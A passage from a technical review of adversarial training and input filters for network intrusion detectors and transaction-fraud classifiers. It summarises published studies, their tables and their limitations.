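Training on a malicious flow raises each weight in proportion to the feature's value and to the gap between the score and 1. The altered flow has a shortness of 0, so the weight on shortness stays at 1.5. With a step size of 1 (large, to make the effect visible), the weight on smallness rises by 0.62 to 1.12 and the constant rises from −1 to −0.38. The altered flow now scores 0.68, and the detector catches it. Training on the unaltered flow would have raised both weights by 0.27 and left the detector relying mainly on shortness.

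The same step also causes a false alarm by raising the score of an ordinary flow, with a shortness of 0 and a smallness of 0.5, from 0.32 to 0.55. The ordinary flows in each batch push the weights back, so training ends in a compromise between detecting attacks and avoiding false alarms.

### One batch of altered flows or new ones every round

*On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes this loop from *adversarial retraining*, in which the defender generates altered samples once, adds them to the training data and trains again. Retraining works for any model, including decision trees, and Apruzzese and colleagues used it to harden their forest-based botnet detector. *Adversarial fine-tuning* saves time by starting with ordinary training and finishing with a few passes over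 only the altered samples.

The samples in a single batch exploit the old detector's mistakes, but the retrained detector makes different ones. Novo and Morla (2020), in *Flow-based detection and proxy-based evasion of encrypted malware C2 traffic*, measured the effect on encrypted traffic between malware and the servers that control it. Their neural network used 86 features of each flow and missed 2.7% of malicious flows. FGSM, with a budget of 0.3 on features scaled from 0 to 1, raised the miss rate to 95.0%.

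Retraining the detector on altered flows cut its miss rate on flows from the same attack to 0.1%. But when the researchers ran FGSM against the retrained detector, it missed 90.2% of the resulting flows. The recovery share is 103% when measured on the first attack's flows, but 5% when measured on flows from the attack on the retrained detector.

Novo and Morla repeated the attack and retraining for several rounds, with three rules for what to keep in the training data. The table gives the share of malicious flows that each detector missed when attacked directly with FGSM.

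| Malicious flows in the training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest altered flows only | 93.1% | 100% | 91.7% | 100% |
| Originals and newest altered flows | 90.2% | 59.7% | 8.9% | 32.9% |
| Originals and all altered flows so far | 99.5% | 14.3% | 0.5% | 3.0% |

Under the rule in the top row, the detector missed nearly all unaltered malware from the second round on. Keeping the originals but discarding older altered flows made the detector vulnerable to earlier attacks again, and the third-round detector missed 85.4% of flows from the first attack. Keeping all original and altered flows worked best, though the training set grows every round. That result covers only one-step attacks, and PGD might still have evaded the detector.

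### The defender's choices

The objective leaves the set S and the mix of training data open, so the defender has to choose:

- The attack that generates the samples. It can be a general one such as PGD, or one that respects the rules of real traffic and usually runs more slowly.
- The budget. A small one leaves larger changes uncovered, while a large one can make malicious flows look so ordinary that the detector raises more false alarms. Some programs start near zero and increase it as training proceeds.
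- The share of altered samples. Many programs weight original and altered flows equally, but even a small share can do damage. *Uncovering and Understanding FPR Manipulation Attack in Industrial IoT Networks* (2026) concerns the reverse attack, which makes ordinary traffic look malicious. One of its neural networks fell to about 52% accuracy during adversarial training with only 5% altered samples, possibly because it used just 18 features.
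- The features that may move. As the work on conserved features found, it can help to hold some of them fixed.

Novo and Morla tested that last choice by retraining one detector for each set of features. The sets were the flow's duration alone, five basic features (duration and the packets and bytes sent each way), 27 core features, and all 86. With the three smaller sets, the attacker could only increase values. The table shows the share of altered malicious flows that each detector missed.

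| Detector | Duration attacked | 5 features attacked | 27 features attacked | All 86 attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not hardened | 35.5% | 58.9% | 83.7% | 95.0% |
| Hardened on duration | 1.6% | 11.6% | 70.1% | 95.2% |
| Hardened on 5 features | 3.3% | 0.3% | 69.0% | 94.0% |
| Hardened on 27 features | 28.5% | 16.1% | 0.1% | 87.2% |
| Hardened on all 86 | 36.1% | 35.0% | 54.4% | 0.1% |

Each detector resisted the attack it had trained on, but the flows seem to come from attacks on the original detector, so those figures probably overstate the resistance. The detectors often protected poorly against other attacks. For example, training against changes to duration recovered only 17% of the recall lost to an attack on 27 features.

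The bottom row is more surprising, because the attacker who can change all 86 features can also change the duration. Yet the detector hardened against that attacker was no better than the undefended one when only the duration changed. When the researchers multiplied each flow's duration by 20, it did worse, missing 84.6% of flows compared with 78.6% for the undefended detector. It had probably learned to recognize the pattern that FGSM leaves when it shifts all the features at once, which helps little when an attacker only makes a connection last longer.

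Abusnaina and colleagues found that adversarial training helped a neural network resist standard attacks such as PGD but not FlowMerge, according to a review by Alatwi and Morisset. FlowMerge blends the features of a malicious flow with those of a real flow from the class the attacker wants to imitate.

### Realistic and unrealistic training examples

PGD is fast and is included in standard software, but it usually produces flows that could not exist. Dyrmishi and colleagues asked whether such examples can still harden a model against realistic attacks, which produce only examples that could exist. In each of three use cases, they hardened one copy of a model on unrealistic examples and another on the same number of realistic ones, then tested both against the realistic attack.

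For text, they fine-tuned a language model that classifies film reviews, tweets or news. The unrealistic attack misspells words, and the realistic one, TextFooler, replaces words with synonyms.

For botnet traffic, they trained neural networks on three botnets from the CTU-13 dataset, generating new adversarial examples throughout training. The unrealistic attack was PGD, which follows the gradient. The realistic attack, FENCE, does too, but it also updates any features that depend on the one it changes. All of the FENCE examples satisfied the researchers' consistency rules, and none of the PGD examples did.

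In the malware case, a random forest classified Windows program files, not network traffic. The researchers retrained it once on altered samples made from 1,500 malicious programs. The realistic attack, AIMED, edits the files themselves and runs them on an isolated machine to check that they still work. The table gives accuracy on realistic altered examples.

| Data | Not hardened | Hardened on unrealistic examples | Hardened on realistic examples |
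|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| News | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| Neris botnet | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Rbot botnet | 84.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Virut botnet | 70.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

Training on PGD examples protected the botnet detectors completely, or 99.70% according to the paper's discussion, but did almost nothing for the malware detector. The malware test used only files that the detector caught before the attack, so the share of lost detections recovered is about 2% for PGD and 80% for AIMED. Raising the number of unrealistic examples from 1,500 to 6,000 made no difference. Examples from MoEvA2, a search program, also made no difference, even though their features all satisfied written rules about Windows files.

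The perfect botnet scores should be treated with some caution. The Rbot detector's area under the ROC curve was 0.635, not far above guessing, and the paper gives no false-positive rates for any of the three detectors, so a detector could have scored perfectly by flagging nearly all traffic. The test also used only gradient-based attacks, so it would not distinguish a robust detector from one whose gradient had merely become uninformative. The Neris result is the most convincing because that detector still separated malicious from ordinary traffic well, with an area under the curve of 0.973.

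Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the contrast by comparing what the attacks changed. *Cosine similarity* measures how closely two attacks match in the proportions by which they change each feature, regardless of size. It is 1 for identical proportions and 0 when the changes have nothing in common. If one attack adds 3 units to a flow's bytes and another adds 2 to the bytes and 1 to the duration, their similarity is 0.89.

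The average similarity between PGD and FENCE ranged from 0.88 to 0.97 for the three botnets. Both attacks made their largest change to the same feature, the bytes sent from port 443, which encrypted web traffic uses. Training the detector to resist PGD therefore also made it resistant to FENCE.

For malware, the similarity between the PGD and AIMED attacks was only 0.39. PGD shifted nearly all of the 24,222 features slightly. AIMED changed 266 features every time, never changed many others, and moved each file roughly two thousand times as far as PGD did. Training on PGD examples barely changed the detector in the region of feature space that AIMED reached.

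The same measure helps explain the odd bottom row in Novo and Morla's results. When one attack changes n features equally and another changes only one of them, their similarity is 1/√n. The similarity to an attack that changes only duration is therefore 0.45 for the set of five features, 0.19 for the 27 and 0.11 for all 86. The detectors hardened on those sets missed 3.3%, 28.5% and 36.1% of flows with a longer duration, so protection fell as similarity fell.

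But similarity cannot be the whole explanation, because misspellings and synonyms had similarities of 0.89 and 0.92 on reviews and tweets, as high as in the botnet tests, and misspellings still gave much less protection. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that the misspelled examples clustered in a small region while the synonym examples spread widely. The use cases also differ in their models and training methods, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the examples. Still, a defender can generate a few realistic examples, check whether PGD changes the same features by similar amounts, and try a small batch before generating a large one.

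### Altering real traffic

FENCE still edits lists of features, but Han, Wang and colleagues changed the packets themselves in *Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors*. Theirs was an early packet-level attack that did not require knowledge of the detector's model. A generative network first generates lists of features close to the boundary between malicious and ordinary traffic. A search program then delays packets and inserts extra ones until the traffic's features are as close as possible to one of those lists. The researchers replayed the altered traffic on a test network and confirmed that the intrusions still worked, although flooding attacks lost some bandwidth.

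The main target was Kitsune, a detector that flags traffic that departs from the normal pattern. In three of six traffic sets, more than 97% of the malicious traffic that Kitsune had previously caught evaded detection.

The researchers then retrained Kitsune on 80% of the proposed feature lists, labelled as malicious, and called the effect "very limited and unstable". Deleting the 20% of features that were easiest to manipulate worked better, reducing the evasion rate by more than 50% in most cases and changing F1 on unaltered traffic by no more than 5%.

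The later work makes the failure less surprising. Han and colleagues retrained on target lists that the altered traffic approached but did not necessarily reach. They did not report retraining on features computed from the altered traffic itself, which would have been a fairer test of adversarial training.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Some recent work still tests a detector only on the attack used to train it. In *Enhancing IoT Intrusion Detection Systems through Adversarial Training* (2025), Gurung, Ghimire and Amsaad trained a detector for household and industrial devices on FGSM examples. It was 95.3% accurate on clean traffic and 94.5% on FGSM examples. Given how Novo and Morla's detectors behaved, we can infer little from this about its accuracy against other attacks.

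*Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (Alatawi, 2026) is a much broader study, covering eight attacks, fifteen models and 6.3 million flows. Alatawi aimed the attacks at one neural network, then passed the altered flows to the other models. Adversarial training cut the average attack success rate from 0.56 to 0.25. The abstract gives the starting rate as 0.41 instead, which would lower the recovery share from about 72% to about 57%.

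Success rates after adversarial training varied widely around the average. FGSM succeeded on 3% of flows and PGD on 5%, while ZOO, which estimates the gradient through queries, succeeded on 44% and a version of the Carlini-Wagner attack on 39%. The same Carlini-Wagner version succeeded only 9% of the time against ensembles of models with no adversarial training.

Alatawi got the best result by adversarially training an ensemble of LightGBM models, which reduced average attack success to 3%. But the training and test flows came from the same eight attack programs. A separate classifier could identify the program behind an altered flow with 97% accuracy, so each program leaves a recognizable pattern, which the ensemble may have learned. Alatawi did not test for this by leaving an attack out of training.

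Simple undefended models can also outperform defended ones. *Enhancing Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) combined adversarial training with an ensemble, which detected 88% of flows altered by a generative network on one dataset and 91% on another. An ordinary nearest-neighbour classifier still had a higher F1 in every condition.

Nasir, Javed and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection*, tried to improve the training itself. Their method, LARAR, measures how far an attack shifts the output h of each layer inside a neural network:

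shift = ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖ / ‖h(x)‖

For each layer, LARAR adds the average shift to the loss, multiplied by a learned weight. The weights are meant to penalize shifts more heavily in the layers that an attack disturbs most. LARAR also attaches a small classifier to each layer and penalizes differences between the network's responses to original and altered flows. The table gives accuracy on the UNSW-NB15 dataset, with recovery shares in brackets.

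| Test | Ordinary network | Earlier adversarial training | LARAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.2% | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| FGSM | 12.5% | 27.0% (18%) | 31.5% (23%) |
| PGD | 8.9% | 28.7% (23%) | 33.2% (28%) |
| Transfer | 15.3% | 38.3% (29%) | 42.5% (34%) |

LARAR improves on the earlier method by four or five percentage points without reducing clean accuracy. It still misclassifies about two thirds of white-box examples in a test with only two classes. These figures seem to include ordinary flows that the attack altered to trigger false alarms, so they do not measure recall alone.

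Even these modest figures may be too high. PGD took ten steps of 0.01 within a budget of 0.3, so it could move a feature by only 0.1 from its random starting point. That would explain why LARAR scored higher under PGD than under FGSM, which moves every feature by the full 0.3. Training used the same short steps, so it rarely exposed the network to the largest changes it would face.

The adaptive layer weights also did not work as intended. Lowering a weight always lowers the total loss, so training kept lowering both weights, from 1 to about −19. The optimizer changes a weight by roughly 0.001 per step, and the approximately 20,600 training steps account for nearly all of that fall. A negative weight rewards the network for being more easily disturbed. Nasir and colleagues credit these weights with the largest gain of any component, but the gain more likely comes from the other components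 or from chance.

All these attacks on UNSW-NB15 could change every feature. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, allowed changes to only 42 of 82 features. The four detectors had no adversarial training and were set to flag about 1% of ordinary flows. They caught between 90.9% and 99.7% of altered flows, even with budgets large enough to roughly double a typical feature, so a defence could restore little detection. The loss of detection depends heavily on the set-up. Li's attacks on a related dataset, also restricted to features the attacker sets, succeeded on nearly half of flows. When Zaro tested three detectors on traffic later than their training data, the weakest one's detection rate fell from 90.9% to 80.3%.

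Zaro then removed one family of attacks at a time from the training data. On average, the random forest caught 76.2% of the missing family, boosted trees caught 40.2%, and the two neural networks caught 25.8% and 22.8%. Resisting altered versions of a known attack evidently differs from recognizing a new kind of attack, so there is little reason to expect training on altered copies to help with the latter.

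### What the training costs

According to Dyrmishi and colleagues, adversarial training of a neural network takes eight to ten times as long as ordinary training. The increase can be smaller when the network is small and the attack is short. In the LARAR tests, one pass through the data took 1.2 minutes with ordinary training, 2.8 with the earlier adversarial method and 3.3 with LARAR. The finished detectors were equally fast, taking 0.8 milliseconds per flow.

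Realistic examples can take far longer to generate than PGD examples. FENCE took about one second per botnet flow, eight times as long as PGD. AIMED took 45 seconds per program, so 1,500 examples take about 19 hours, compared with three seconds for PGD.

The effect of adversarial training on clean data varies. For the Virut botnet, the area under the ROC curve on clean data fell from 0.800 to 0.788 with PGD training and to 0.719 with FENCE training, which uses realistic examples. Both methods gave a perfect score under attack. The PGD training stopped altering each flow as soon as the flow evaded the detector, a variation meant to protect performance on clean data.

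Of the drawbacks of adversarial training, researchers report false alarms least often. Novo and Morla describe the losses from hardening as slight. Precision fell from 92.7% to no lower than 86%, and no detector missed more than 6% of unaltered malware. But half of their test flows were malicious, and on such data a detector with 86% precision that catches 95% of malware flags about 15% of ordinary flows, twice the original detector's 7.3%. On a network with a million ordinary flows a day, that would mean about 150,000 false alarms instead of 73,000.

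## Adversarial training of transaction classifiers

Adversarial training needs a simulated attacker who makes the changes a real one would make. PGD sometimes does this well enough for network flows, because an attacker can make small changes to numbers such as byte counts and durations. Attacks on payment systems are harder to simulate because many fields, such as card brand and device type, are categories that can't be changed gradually. A fraudster who lowers the payment amount also steals less, and can change features that summarize a card's past payments only indirectly.

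Fraud is also rare. If 0.2% of payments are fraudulent, a training batch of 500 contains one fraud on average. If a program alters every input, nearly all its computation goes to honest payments, which nobody is trying to disguise. The two largest tests on real payments, one by the fraud-detection company Feedzai and one on the shopping site Taobao, therefore altered only the frauds.

### Carrying an attack through feature engineering

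Melo, Romano and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, most of them at Feedzai, let the simulated attacker change only the raw fields of a payment. One round of their training goes as follows:

1. Pick a share of the frauds in the training data.
2. For each one, try changes to the raw fields, recompute the features that depend on them, and keep the change that lowers the fraud score most within a cost limit.
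3. Continue training the detector, a set of boosted trees, with the altered frauds in place of the originals.
4. Attack a separate set of frauds afresh, and stop when the detector no longer improves on them.

An invented example shows why recomputing matters. Suppose the €480 payment is the card's fifth in 24 hours and the other four totaled €320. The bank computes the total, the average, and the ratio of this payment to the average. The fraudster then cuts the payment to €180.

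| Feature | Original | Only the amount edited | Change carried through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | €480 | €180 | €180 |
| Total in 24 hours | €800 | €800 | €500 |
| Average in 24 hours | €160 | €160 | €100 |
| Amount divided by average | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.8 |

The new average is the old one plus the change in the amount divided by the number of payments, or 160 + (180 − 480)/5 = 100. No real payment could produce the middle column. A detector trained on such records would learn to rely on the total and the ratio, which appear not to change when the amount does. In real payments both fall with the amount, so making a smaller purchase helps a fraudster evade detection more than the training attack allowed for.

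The effects of changing a payment's time are harder to compute, because moving a payment changes which other payments fall inside the 24 hours. Recomputing every history for every attempted change would take too long, so Melo and colleagues estimate the results. For a busy shop, where one payment barely affects the monthly count, they look up the shop's average for the new hour. For a single card, they train a regression model to predict the new history from the original payment and the delay. They remove the features that this model predicts badly and find no significant drop in the detector's performance.

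The search changes one payment at a time. It doesn't cover a fraudster who first builds up a harmless-looking history with several small purchases.

To set the cost limit, Melo and colleagues interviewed fraud experts and gave each kind of change a cost in points. Making every kind of change at once costs 100 points.

| Change | Cost |
|---|---|
| Internet connection | 3 |
| Location | 4 |
| Time, by up to a week | up to 18 |
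| Amount, from 2% to 500% of the original | up to 26 |
| New card of the same kind | 33 |
| Completely different card | 49 |

The penalty for changing a transaction's time or amount grows with the logarithm of the change. Cutting the amount from €480 to €180 would add roughly 6.5 points. With a limit of 30 points, the attacker can change the amount freely but never the card. Melo and colleagues describe the values as illustrative.

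### The test on Feedzai's card data

Melo and colleagues used data from a payment network. They kept every card with a fraud but only 5% of the other cards, which left about 34 million online payments with a fraud rate of 1.2%. They trained on the first ten weeks, tuned on the next four and tested on the last six. Before any attack, the detector caught 58% of frauds at a false-positive rate of 1%. Their main score is close to the average recall over all false-positive rates up to 1%, and the undefended detector scored 0.42.

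According to the paper, adversarial training prevents performance drops of about 30% under moderate attacks. The undefended detector did no better than guessing under the most aggressive attacks, which include switching cards. The adversarially trained detectors scored 4% to 7% lower than the undefended one on unaltered payments, and the largest loss came from training against the most aggressive attacks.

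The 30% is the size of the drop avoided, not the share of the lost score recovered. The paper presents the test results as graphs, but its stated figures set an upper limit on that share. If the undefended detector keeps 70% of its clean score under attack, and the defended detector reaches 93% to 96% of that clean score when nobody attacks, then the defended detector cannot exceed 93% to 96% under attack either. It therefore recovers at most 23/30 to 26/30 of the loss, or 77% to 87%.

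Altering 5% of the training frauds was enough to make the detector robust, and it lowered the clean score on the tuning data by about 1%. Altering a higher share made the detector robust in fewer rounds but lowered its clean score further. The detector trained against an attacker limited to 30 points resisted small attacks better than detectors trained with higher limits, so a bank that can block stolen cards quickly might prefer the lower limit.

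This is among the better tests of adversarial training in fraud detection, because the attacks were payments that could actually be made and the researchers searched for new ones against each retrained detector. Its main weakness is that the same kind of search produced the attacks for both training and testing. A fraudster who used a different method, or whose costs differed from the experts' estimates, might evade detection more often.

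### Setting the budget in money

A limit of 30 points says nothing about whether an attack is worth making. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, by Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, sets the limit in money instead. Its *cost-bounded* training keeps the min-max objective of ordinary adversarial training but replaces the limit on the size of the change:

min over θ of E [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], subject to c(x, x + δ) ≤ ε

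Here c is the attacker's total cost of altering the features, and ε is the budget, in money, that all the alterations share. Raising a feature can cost more than lowering it.

PGD cannot move directly from one category to another, so Kireev and colleagues give each category its own number, 1 for the current one and 0 for the rest, and let the simulated attacker use fractions. If switching from an Android phone to an iPhone costs €2, a record that is half of each costs €1, even though no such phone exists. The simulated attacker therefore has more options than a real one, which makes the training more cautious but can reduce accuracy.

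A single budget for every fraud still ignores how much each one earns. *Utility-bounded* training gives each payment its own limit:

ε(x) = max(0, g(x) − τ)

where g(x) is what the fraudster gains if the payment passes and τ is the smallest profit worth the trouble. In an invented case with τ at €20, a fraudster would spend up to €460 to get a €480 payment through, but only €40 on a €60 one. A flat budget of €100 would protect the large payment too little and the small one against attacks that lose money. The formula assumes that the attack leaves the gain unchanged, which is false when the fraudster lowers the amount, though Kireev and colleagues report that dropping the assumption made little difference to their results.

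The attack used to test the defended models changes one feature at a time and uses only real categories. It is a strong test because the evasions it found against an undefended TabNet cost on average only 3% more than the cheapest possible ones. On the IEEE-CIS payment data, it got nearly every input past that network, for an average profit of $125.

Cost-bounded training worked there as intended. An attacker made a substantial profit only by spending more than the budget assumed in training. But when that budget was $30, the detector lost so much accuracy that blanking the features a fraudster can change was the better choice.

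The second dataset, HomeCredit, holds about 300,000 home loan applications, and the attacker could change 28 of the 33 features used. Blanking those 28 cut accuracy from 68.0% to 55.6%, not far above the 50% of random guessing, so there is more to gain from a better defence. Cost-bounded training barely helped against attackers who choose their targets by profit, and with a budget of $4,000 it could increase their gains. Utility-bounded training that guarded only against attackers seeking at least $1 million lowered the attack success rate by 40% without affecting accuracy.

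Kireev and colleagues conclude that a defender who doesn't know the attacker's aims should use the utility-bounded version, which performed about as well as the cost-bounded one against attackers with a fixed budget. That seems right for payments, where every record includes the amount at stake. Unlike Feedzai's method, theirs needs a model with a gradient, which rules out boosted trees. It also treats the changeable features as independent, so lowering the amount of a purchase would not change the card's average. Nobody has yet combined the money budget with Feedzai's recomputed histories, although the two ideas fit together well.

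### Fake purchases on Taobao

The highest recovery share for any transaction detector comes from *Securing the Deep Fraud Detector in Large-Scale E-Commerce Platform* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2019). The paper deals with fake purchases rather than card theft. Sellers on Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese shopping site, pay for these purchases to push their goods up the rankings.

The inputs to Taobao's neural network include how often a buyer interacted with each category of goods in the past month, for example by adding an item to the shopping cart. Two thirds of the fake purchases came from accounts with no such interactions, compared with 4% of honest purchases. Operators of fake accounts can hide this difference by having scripts browse before buying, and some already do. Guo and colleagues therefore let the attacker add interactions, but not remove them or change the prices or the scores that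 reflect an account's past suspicious activity.

Adding 30 interactions, chosen to do the most harm, severely weakened the detector. The researchers then retrained it on a mix of original and altered frauds. They generated the altered frauds with a fast attack that adds one interaction at a time where, judging by the gradient, the score will fall most. They also tested the retrained detector against slower and stronger attacks. One is a search that can undo earlier additions, which takes about two minutes per purchase, compared with a tenth of a second for the fast attack. The table gives average precision (PR-AUC) on test data with about 30 honest purchases for each fake one.

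| Attack, with up to 30 added interactions | Undefended | Retrained | Recovery share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.892 | 0.890 | n/a |
| Fast attack used in training | 0.409 | 0.875 | 96% |
| Slower search | 0.238 | 0.875 | 97% |

The retrained detector performed almost as well on clean data as before. With 50 added interactions, more than were used in training, its average precision never fell below 0.859.

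There are two reasons to treat the 97% with caution. The paper does not explicitly state that the researchers reran the attacks against the retrained detector, though their attack programs take the tested model as an input, which suggests they did. It also does not include a comparison with a detector that uses no browsing features. Some of the recovery may come from the retrained detector relying on the other features, which the attacker could not change.

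Oddly, average precision rose to 0.902, higher than with no attack, when a crude one-step attack added up to 40 interactions. The retrained detector apparently treated a few extra interactions of the right kind as a sign of fraud. The slower search stops when no small change lowers the score, so it could miss a bigger change that works. The attacks could add at most 50 interactions, while honest shoppers who browsed at all averaged 208.

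According to a footnote in the paper, Taobao has trained its deployed detector this way since the Double 11 sale of November 2018. Guo and colleagues give no figures on how much fake trade the detector caught after that, or on how the sellers responded.

### Models that read a sequence of transactions

Some banks feed a client's transactions in order, rather than as averages, to a neural network of the kind used for text. Each transaction, consisting of a merchant category and an amount, is treated like a word. In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Models for Financial Transaction Records*, Fursov, Morozov and colleagues (2021) attacked such models using data from three financial institutions. The models predicted a client's age band, whether the client would leave, or whether they would default on a loan. None was built to detect fraud, but they take in data the same way as models that are.

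A client cannot rewrite past transactions but can make new ones, so the most realistic attacks add a few purchases to the end of the transaction history. The researchers chose these purchases using a substitute model trained on separate data. On one of the age datasets, adding two purchases changed the prediction for 88% of clients. The purchase amounts hardly mattered because the model relied mainly on the merchant category. The attack is therefore cheap, and a limit on spending alone would do little to rule it out.

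Adversarial training made the network resist most individual attacks after about 15,000 altered sequences. That is more than three for every original, as 65% of the dataset's 6,886 clients were used for the model under attack. Success was measured as the share of predictions the attack left unchanged, so a model that gave every client the same answer would score 100%.

One attack still worked after adversarial training. It replaces transactions throughout the history with ones that a language model, trained on real sequences, rates as plausible in context. Fursov and colleagues also trained a *discriminator*, a second network for distinguishing altered sequences from real ones, but it largely failed to detect this attack. The table shows the discriminator's accuracy on equal numbers of altered and real sequences, where guessing would score 50%.

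| Attack | Age, first dataset | Age, second dataset | Leaving | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces, using the language model | 50.0% | 62.3% | 66.1% | 42.2% |
| Replaces, using FGSM | 49.3% | 94.6% | 80.0% | 95.3% |
| Adds at the end, using the language model | 99.8% | 98.6% | 96.7% | 98.8% |
| Adds at the end, using FGSM | 100% | 99.5% | 99.1% | 100% |

The split favors banks because the discriminator catches the attacks that a client could actually carry out. The FGSM additions were easy to spot partly because they used very few merchant categories. An attacker who knew about the discriminator would choose less conspicuous purchases, which the study did not test. Because attackers are rare, even 99% accuracy could mean many more false alarms than attackers caught.

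### A competition between attackers and defenders

Some of the same researchers later organized a contest, described in *Designing an attack-defense game* (Zaytsev, Kovaleva and colleagues, 2023). They gave participants a neural network that predicts loan defaults from at least 300 transactions per client. Attackers could change up to ten of them, with amounts in the normal range for the merchant category. The 58 entrants in the attack track had full access to the network at first, and within about two weeks they cut its area under the ROC curve from around 0.69 to 0.25, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

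When participants then had to attack secret models built by other participants, the average loss fell to about 0.05. Attacks designed on one type of model did little more damage to another type than random changes did. Zaytsev and colleagues conclude that concealing the model is the most effective defence, but this is true only while the model stays secret and nobody builds a close copy.

Adversarial training did not win the competition, whose organizers found that three published versions of it lowered performance on clean data. The best entrants used boosted trees on totals and averages computed from the transactions. The winning team combined five such models, three of which used no features that the attack could change, and added a filter that removes altered-looking transactions before they reach the models. The next table shows how these parts performed against an attack designed for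 a single boosted-tree model.

| Defence | Clean area under the ROC curve | Under attack | Recovery share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 0.742 | 0.378 | n/a |
| Two models | 0.743 | 0.425 | 13% |
| Five models | 0.752 | 0.535 | 43% |
| Five models and filter | 0.753 | 0.716 | 93% |

The filter accounts for more than half of the recovery. But it was trained on examples of several attacks, and none of the attacks in the organizers' comparison was designed to get past it, so the 93% is weak evidence of performance against an adaptive attacker. The contest also rewarded attackers for making reliable borrowers look like defaulters, which no applicant would want, so the damage to the single model looks worse than it would from evasion alone.

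### Recent results on credit scoring

Baviskar (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning*, says adversarial training recovers a substantial part of a model's lost usefulness. The abstract mentions fraud detection, but the paper's demonstration uses credit-default data, and fraud is discussed only as an extension. A PGD attack with a budget of 0.05 lowered the area under the ROC curve from 0.735 to 0.658. Adversarial training raised it to 0.666 under attack, recovering about 11% of the loss.

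Even that estimate may be too high, because adversarial training also raised the clean score from 0.735 to 0.743. The attack lowered both models' scores by 0.077, so the training produced a slightly better model that was no less sensitive to attack. Training did make the predicted probabilities more accurate under attack, reducing the average gap between predicted and actual default rates from about 8 percentage points to 3. This matters to a lender that prices loans by risk, but it does not help the lender rank a dishonest applicant correctly.

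Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, tested models against attacks other than those used in training. They used loans from Lending Club, an American platform where individuals lent to one another, and confined the attacks to fields that applicants can change. Training on FGSM or PGD protected well against other gradient attacks but poorly against random corruption of the fields. Training on a mixture of attacks gave the most even protection and preserved performance on clean data. Novo and Morla saw a similar pattern in malware traffic. A mixture is the safer choice, though it covers only the kinds of attack included in training.

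### Real transactions and public data

The strongest results in this area come from private records, and the results that outsiders can check come mostly from public data.

| Study | Data | What the model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Melo and colleagues | Private records of a payment network | Card fraud |
| Guo and colleagues | Private records of Taobao | Fake purchases |
| Fursov and colleagues | Client records from three financial institutions | Age, leaving, loan default |
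| Zaytsev and colleagues | Published bank records, anonymised | Loan default |
| Kireev and colleagues | Public data, including IEEE-CIS and HomeCredit | Fraud, loan default, Twitter bots |
| Niewzwaag and colleagues | Public Lending Club data | Loan repayment |

Anonymizing the data limits what a defence test can cover. The competition's organizers rescaled the amounts and added noise, so nobody can calculate how much money a change would cost. Many IEEE-CIS features come already computed, with their meanings withheld, so testers cannot do as Feedzai did and update a card's history to reflect a changed amount. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Robust Fraud Detection in Financial Systems* (Kapdi, 2026) reports that TRADES significantly improved robustness on IEEE-CIS. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that penalizes differences between a model's answers to original and altered inputs.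 The dataset cannot show whether the improvement would carry over to payments that a fraudster could make.

The frauds in the Feedzai and Taobao data were real, but the researchers used their own programs to alter them to evade detection. Tan and colleagues found that adversarial training helped little at best on payments from an actual wave of evasion.

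## Detecting and rejecting altered inputs

A defender can also leave the detector as it is and add a *filter*, a second model that predicts whether someone has altered an input. The bank or network operator then blocks flagged inputs or sends them to an investigator. Filters work with any detector, including boosted trees and systems already in use. GAMER filters inputs by comparing its two models' scores, and the winning team in the loan-default contest also used a filter.

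A filter can block ordinary inputs that the detector would have passed, so the false alarms that matter are those of the filter and detector together. Developers of filters often point out that the original detector keeps its performance on clean data, but that doesn't count the inputs the filter blocks.

### Filters trained on known attacks

The most direct design is a classifier trained on original inputs and on copies altered by standard attacks. In TAD, Debicha and colleagues build one through *transfer learning*, which means reusing a trained network for a related task. They copy the layers of a neural network that already detects intrusions, add two new ones and retrain the copy to separate altered flows from original ones. In an early test on FGSM examples, accuracy was about 97% when they retrained the whole copy and 84% to 86% when they trained only the new layers.

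The full version divides the features into groups, nine for the NSL-KDD dataset and five for CIC-IDS2017. Each group has its own small network and filter, and the Dempster-Shafer rule, a formula for combining degrees of belief, merges the filters' outputs. Some filters were almost perfect while others did no better than guessing, because an attack may change features in only a few groups. The researchers also tried attaching three filters to successive layers of a single network, but their outputs were nearly identical and combining them helped little.

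They used FGSM, PGD and two attacks that search for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool. They limited changes to 10% and kept features such as the protocol fixed. The next table gives accuracy on NSL-KDD for filters trained on one attack and tested on each of the four. Half of every test set was clean, so guessing would score 50%.

| Trained on | FGSM | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | DeepFool |
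|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.9% | 95.4% | 51.0% | 86.8% |
| PGD | 93.5% | 99.1% | 51.1% | 79.2% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 61.4% | 54.3% | 93.1% | 80.0% |
| DeepFool | 80.8% | 72.3% | 52.7% | 100% |

The filters average 98% accuracy on the attack used in training but 72% on the other three. On CIC-IDS2017, the averages are 99% and 83%. A filter trained on FGSM is almost useless against Carlini-Wagner on both datasets. At 51% accuracy, it flags altered flows only two percentage points more often than clean ones. Training on all four attacks raised accuracy to between 88% and 100%, but left no unfamiliar attack to test.

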